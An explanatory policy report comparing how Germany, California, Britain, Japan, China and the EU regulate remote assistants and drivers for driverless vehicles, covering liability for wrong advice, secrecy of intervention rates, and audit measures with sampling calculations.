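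A company with several kinds of machine could still run them from one building, with shared backup power and the same incident managers. It should be more cautious about sharing operators, because someone who approves parcels every few seconds gets into a rhythm that would be dangerous when answering a ship's alarm. If the company pools its operators, the software should rank requests by how long each machine can safely wait, so that a drone with two minutes of battery left goes ahead of any stopped taxi that isn't blocking anyone.

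## What does the law require, and what can outsiders check?

Where the vehicles drive determines whether a company may pool its operators, hire them abroad or let one person look after 50 vehicles. The table compares the main rules for driverless road vehicles. In Germany and Japan a named person has to supervise. British law puts the duty on a licensed company, and European Union law mostly covers the vehicle.

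| Rules | Who must be on duty | Qualifications | Powers or duties | Vehicles per person | Who normally pays after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, driverless vehicles | A technical supervisor | Engineering or technician's qualification, maker's training, licence | Release a manoeuvre, switch off self-driving | No set limit | The vehicle's keeper, through its insurer |
| Germany, remote driving | A remote driver | Aged 21, three years' licence, training | All the driving | One at a time | The keeper, and the driver if at fault |
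| California, test vehicles | Staff for the emergency line, plus assistants or drivers as the design requires | Licence, certification for each task | Immobilise the vehicle, follow emergency officials' directions | No set limit | The company, under ordinary injury law |
| United Kingdom | A licensed operating company | Left to regulations | Detect and deal with problems | None in the Act | The vehicle's insurer |
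| Japan | A supervisor, on board or remote | Training, but no driving licence | Monitor, end the trip, summon help | None in the Act | The company running the vehicle |
| China, 2023 taxi guidelines | A remote safety officer | Training and a professional qualification | Monitor and act in an emergency | Three | In Shenzhen, the owner or manager |
| European Union, vehicle approval | Depends on the vehicle's design and national law | National law | Assist, but not drive | No set limit | National law; the maker for a defect |

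### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has the most detailed rules for operations-centre staff. The main text is the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909), which the government publishes on its website Gesetze im Internet with amendments up to May 2026. Under the Act, a technical supervisor must be able to switch off a vehicle's self-driving and approve manoeuvres, but doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time.

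If a driverless car can get past a broken-down lorry only by crossing a solid line, it must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. A supervisor who cannot tell what the picture shows therefore has no legal duty to approve it.

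If the software is stuck for another reason, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle carries out itself. The vehicle must check the instruction and stop if the manoeuvre would endanger people. American companies promise something similar, but Germany makes it a condition of driving on public roads. However, the condition only covers danger to people that the software can detect. In a case like the Austin school bus, software that had misread the signals might still find the lane clear.

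The supervisor must also contact the passengers immediately when a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. California's 30-second limits don't include this protection.

A separate ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Gesetze im Internet, 2022), sets the qualifications for supervisors. A supervisor needs a degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They must also complete the manufacturer's training, hold a licence for that class of vehicle and have no more than three penalty points.

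The supervisor may let helpers who aren't engineers answer requests if they have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These helpers retrain with the manufacturer at least once a year and take a practical test that includes simulated faults. The test seems more relevant to the job than an engineering degree, since an aerospace engineer has no obvious advantage in judging whether a police officer is waving a car through.

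Two other provisions would be awkward for a large fleet. The company has to tell the authority immediately whenever it adds or replaces one of these people. Before a vehicle leaves a minimal risk condition, the supervisor has to investigate why it stopped and whether the stop was necessary, and record the result. But if the vehicle endangers or obstructs traffic, the company has to remove it at once and investigate afterwards. Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut. If all of them had counted as minimal risk conditions and each investigation had taken two minutes, the investigations would have taken 53 hours in total.

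Few German fleets are large enough to test these rules. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, complains in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the move from trials to regular service has stalled while other countries advance faster. It wants rules that are more practical and cheaper to follow, which would benefit its members. Slow progress alone doesn't show that the staffing rules are to blame.

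### Germany's limit on delay for remote driving

Germany regulates remote driving through a separate ordinance, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), in force from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030. The remote driver and the equipment must both be in Germany. The driver must work for the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, and must have held a European Union, Swiss or similar licence continuously for three years. Training topics include delay, video faults, motion sickness from screens and communication with the police.

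A remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time. The freight arrangement in which 125 people served 250 trucks could still meet that limit, because each person switched trucks between trips.

The ordinance also includes a figure that American regulators have never set. If the delay for the picture and the delay for the command add up to more than 0.2 seconds, the driver has to slow down. The adjusted speed is:

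adjusted speed = original speed × 0.2 / total delay in seconds

The car then travels no further during the longer delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds at its original speed, which is 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. With a total delay of 0.25 seconds, the limit falls from 50 to 40 km/h, and with Motional's 0.38 seconds it would fall to about 26 km/h. Motional doesn't drive its cars remotely and may measure delay differently, so this only shows how the rule works.

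The driver's screen must show the measured delay, the car's path and its estimated stopping distance. The keeper must commission an independent study of safety and of the effects on the drivers, with a final report 36 months after the vehicle is registered. Studies of the first vehicles should therefore be ready before the ordinance expires, giving the government some evidence for deciding what should replace it.

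### California's assistants and drivers

California's April 2026 rules base their definitions of a remote assistant and a remote driver on the 2021 edition of J3016. They specify that an assistant may also give a vehicle new goals or tasks, or alert it to the need for a minimal risk condition. They also specify that changing gear counts as remote driving.

The table gives the duties that the California DMV sets for test vehicles.

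| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| State permit for each person | No | Yes |
| Licence | Valid | Valid, and held for three years |
| Driving record | No stated standard | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash with injury or death, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Training and tests | The driving system, its tools, when to pass a case on | The same subjects |
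| Certification | For each type of request | For each type of driving task |
| Fatigue | No stated duty | The company describes how it assesses and reduces fatigue |

The rules do not specify which country must issue an assistant's licence. Companies must record where each person's licence comes from, which suggests the DMV expected some to come from elsewhere.

The California DMV first proposed individual permits for assistants too, and San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, supported including them. The DMV dropped the idea after companies objected. It reasoned that permits mainly serve to monitor driving records, that assistants do not drive, and that permits for staff with high turnover would be a burden. This is a fair argument against permits, since a clean driving record is little evidence of how well someone reads a video picture. But a tired assistant can release a car at the wrong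 moment, so the same argument is a weak reason to leave assistants out of the fatigue rule.

California does not set a ratio of vehicles to assistants. Instead, each company explains to the DMV how it assigns requests and decides how many people must be available. This approach accounts for changes in workload better than a fixed ratio would, provided that someone at the DMV checks the company's calculation.

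### What the safety case must contain

A company that wants a permit also has to describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless testing and commercial service, the description has to cover the centre:

- what triggers a request for remote assistance, and how quickly staff respond
- what staff see, such as camera pictures and speed, and how this helps them understand the scene
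- the average and maximum latency, and how the company tested that the system copes with them
- how the company trains its remote staff
- how it handles incidents, rehearses its response and investigates causes afterwards

The DMV's examples of rehearsals are simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency. The DMV doesn't say how often companies must hold them. It also doesn't set a maximum latency or response time for ordinary requests, so a company could describe a slow service accurately and still meet the reporting duty. The DMV would then have to decide whether the service was safe enough.

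Tesla and Aurora gave Senator Markey no latency figures, but an applicant for one of these permits must give its own to the DMV. The public may never see those figures, because the state protects trade secrets. The DMV may hire outside experts to review a safety case, but those experts are also bound by confidentiality.

The DMV also dropped a proposal to make companies resubmit the safety case within ten business days of a material change. Companies now submit a description of the safety case when they apply for certain permits or when the DMV asks. They must report material changes to staff training within ten business days, but the DMV might take much longer to learn of a cut in the number of night staff.

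California's DMV can now penalise a company by restricting its fleet size, operating area, speed or driving in bad weather, according to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For example, if a centre can safely support only 900 cars, the DMV could limit the fleet to 900 instead of closing the whole service.

### Britain, Japan, China and the European Union

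When nobody in a vehicle is responsible for it, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operating company to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The Act leaves most details, including staff qualifications, to regulations. In 2025 ministers planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on legal reform, recommended that the government ban remote driving from abroad until there are international agreements on enforcement. The commission was concerned that British police cannot easily investigate or arrest a driver in another country.

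Japan has allowed driverless services under its Road Traffic Act since April 2023. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who may be on board or at a remote centre. If the remote monitoring equipment stops working properly, the supervisor must end the automated trip at once. After a crash, they must call the fire service (which runs Japan's ambulances), report to the police and send someone to the scene. The supervisor is not legally a driver and does not need a driving licence. Japan requires training for the job but not an engineering qualification, which Germany does require.

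The Chinese transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 let fully driverless taxis use remote safety officers in approved areas, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that the freeze on permits after the Wuhan stoppage was nationwide and led to industry-wide reviews and falling share prices. The draft national standard of June 2026 covers how the vehicle itself responds when remote help fails. This would address a lost connection far better than extra officers, who could not reach the cars either.

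European Union law mainly covers approval of the vehicle. Regulation 2022/1426 allows for a "remote intervention operator" outside the vehicle but does not let that person drive it. Member states decide who may run a service and how to license the staff. A vehicle with EU approval does not need separate German approval, but the company still needs a technical supervisor under German law and permission for its operating area.

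### The gap in American federal law

In the United States, the federal government regulates the safety of vehicles and can order recalls, while the states license drivers and set traffic rules. Remote assistance does not fit neatly into either role. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for staff qualifications, response times or work from abroad. It wants stricter safeguards for vehicles with nobody on board than for those with a safety driver.

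The 2026 bills in Congress on where truck assistants are located and on emergency standards would fill part of the gap, but the public still wouldn't know how often remote staff give wrong answers. A company can also face different rules when its cars cross a state line, even though the same people in the same room are helping them.

### Who pays for wrong advice

Suppose an operator wrongly tells a stopped driverless taxi that a school bus's signals are off. The taxi drives on and hits a child. The operator gave the wrong answer, but the company chose the question, trained the operator and built the software that accepted the answer.

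In Germany the family would normally claim from the keeper, which is liable for injuries even if it did nothing wrong. The keeper's insurer pays. The law firm CMS's explainer *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* confirms that the company running a remotely driven vehicle counts as its keeper.

The operator's personal liability depends on their job. The law treats a remote driver as a driver, who must also pay unless they can show they were not at fault. A technical supervisor is not a driver, so the family would have to prove the supervisor was negligent. The insurer might also try to recover money from the manufacturer by arguing that the vehicle should have refused a manoeuvre that endangered a child.

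An American family would more likely have to prove negligence, a defective product or both. Courts ordinarily hold an employer responsible for an employee's negligence at work, so the family could sue the company without choosing between the operator and the software. If a contractor employs the operator, as with Waymo's staff in the Philippines, the company might argue that the contractor is responsible. The family could reply that the company designed and supervised the work, but this dispute would make the case longer and more expensive.

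British law should spare the family much of this, because the insurer pays if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A taxi that has received advice is probably still driving itself, because it controls its own movement, but a remotely driven taxi is not. Different insurance rules could therefore apply depending on whether the operator was advising the taxi or driving it.

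In Japan, the company running the vehicle pays for injuries unless it can prove, among other things, that it took due care. Under Shenzhen's rules, the owner or manager pays when a fully driverless car is at fault, and can then seek compensation from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for a faulty digital service that the product needs to work. Courts will have to decide whether that includes a wrong answer from a human operator.

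It seems best to pay the injured person first and divide the cost afterwards, since the companies have the records and can afford lawyers. Making operators pay personally for honest mistakes would discourage them from reporting errors, and an operator who had a few seconds to answer a badly worded question is rarely the only person at fault.

Dividing the cost fairly requires evidence. Under the German Act, the keeper has to store commands and information sent to the vehicle, the latency, and the number and times of released manoeuvres. The list does not include the video the operator saw, which would probably be the most important evidence in a case like Austin. Injured people can obtain data they need for a claim. A good rule would require companies to keep the exact picture and question shown to the operator, the operator's answer, and a record of why the software accepted it.

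### Why the intervention rate is secret

Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff help, and all seven declined to say. His office's report does not record their reasons. The best available guide to those reasons is the industry's successful campaign against a similar statistic in California.

Companies testing in California used to report disengagements, the occasions when someone or something switched off self-driving. They argued that the total took a lot of work to compile and revealed little about safety, because it included precautionary and routine cases. The DMV agreed and replaced it with a count of system failures. A company could object to publishing its rate of help requests for the same reason, since a check that the cabin is clean would count as much as a question about a school bus. It could also fairly say that the rate would reveal its costs to competitors.

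A stronger objection is that if newspapers ranked companies by how often their cars asked for help, each company would have a reason to raise the threshold for asking. The company with the lowest published figure might then have the most dangerous cars.

Markey's office argues that companies should tell the public how much human help their cars need, because they advertise the cars as driving themselves. Outsiders could also use the figure, for example, to check a company's staffing or estimate how many cars would stop if the centre lost its connection.

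California's new reports will not fill this gap. They count an "immobilization" only when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, so a car that waits ten minutes for advice and then drives on is not counted. Probably only about 60 of the 1,593 long stops during the power cut would have been counted.

Germany shows that a regulator can collect better data. Its vehicle authority can obtain the number and times of released manoeuvres, along with the times when self-driving was in use, and calculate an hourly rate. It may also share non-personal data with universities for research. American regulators could start with confidential monthly reports by type of request, then publish the totals once companies count them the same way. The objections justify defining the figure carefully and publishing others beside it, but not keeping all of it secret.

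### Five measures for an auditor

An auditor needs several measures because a company can improve any one of them at the expense of another.

| Measure | What to count | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles | Every request, by type, including those the car withdraws | A higher threshold reduces it |
| Slowest 1% of answers | Time from the car's request to a usable answer | Leaving out withdrawn requests hides long waits |
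| Wrong approvals | Answers that allowed an unsafe or illegal movement | Reviewers may accept the operator's mistake |
| Missed calls | Cases in which the car should have requested help but didn't | The centre has no record of them |
| Time to clear a stopped vehicle | Time from the stop until the lane is free | Starting the clock when a crew sets off shortens it |

The number of requests can also mislead, because some take longer to answer than others. Suppose one company's cars request help every 15 miles and each answer takes ten seconds, while another's request help every 60 miles and each answer takes two minutes. The second company's cars make a quarter as many requests per mile, but over 60 miles they use 120 seconds of human help, compared with 40 for the first company's cars.

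The average wait can be short even when some waits are dangerously long. The example fleet of 1,500 cars, each making one request an hour, sends 36,000 requests a day. If 99% are answered in three seconds and the rest in five minutes, the average wait is only six seconds, but 360 requests a day wait five minutes, some of them perhaps from cars stopped on tram tracks. The auditor should therefore look at the slowest 1%, separately for urgent requests and for each hour of the night.

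When reviewing wrong approvals, the first reviewer should see only what the operator saw and answer the same question before learning the operator's answer. A second reviewer can then use the full recording to check whether the picture was misleading. The two reviews distinguish an operator's mistake from a poor camera view or a bad question.

Missed calls leave no request to review, so the auditor can start with hard braking, police notices, complaints and emergency calls. Comparing two separate lists can also give a rough idea of how many cases neither has found:

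estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B / cases on both lists

Suppose a search of driving logs finds 40 missed calls and the city's records contain 30, with 20 on both lists. The lists together contain 50 different cases and the estimated total is 60, so about ten are probably missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. But serious blockages tend to appear on both, so the true total is probably higher than 60.

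The measure of how long it takes to clear stopped vehicles should cover those that eventually drive away by themselves. The auditor should add up the minutes of blocked road as well as the number of stops.

### What a sample can prove

Suppose an auditor randomly selects 3,000 answers and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be about 0.1%. If it were, the chance of finding no mistakes in the sample would be:

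0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to 36 wrong answers among 36,000 requests a day. When the auditor finds no mistakes, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers checked. If the auditor finds three mistakes, the limit rises to about 0.26%, or 93 wrong answers a day.

To show that the fleet's operators together give no more than one wrong answer a day, reviewers would have to check 108,000 answers, about three days' worth, and find no mistakes. At a minute each, this would take 1,800 hours, close to a working year for one person. This assumes the reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch only half, finding none in a sample of 3,000 answers could still mean up to 72 wrong answers a day.

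The sample also has to cover the conditions that matter, because an auditor can learn little from one quiet week in June about how staff answer during a December power cut. The auditor should spread the sample across nights, cities, and both new and experienced staff, and should draw it from the complete records, because the calculation is worthless if the company chooses which answers to submit.

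Like a company's own reviewers, the auditor should deliberately pick out rare and dangerous requests. If 20 of a day's 36,000 requests concern school buses, a random sample of 3,000 would include one or two of them. Checking all 20 would take about 20 minutes.
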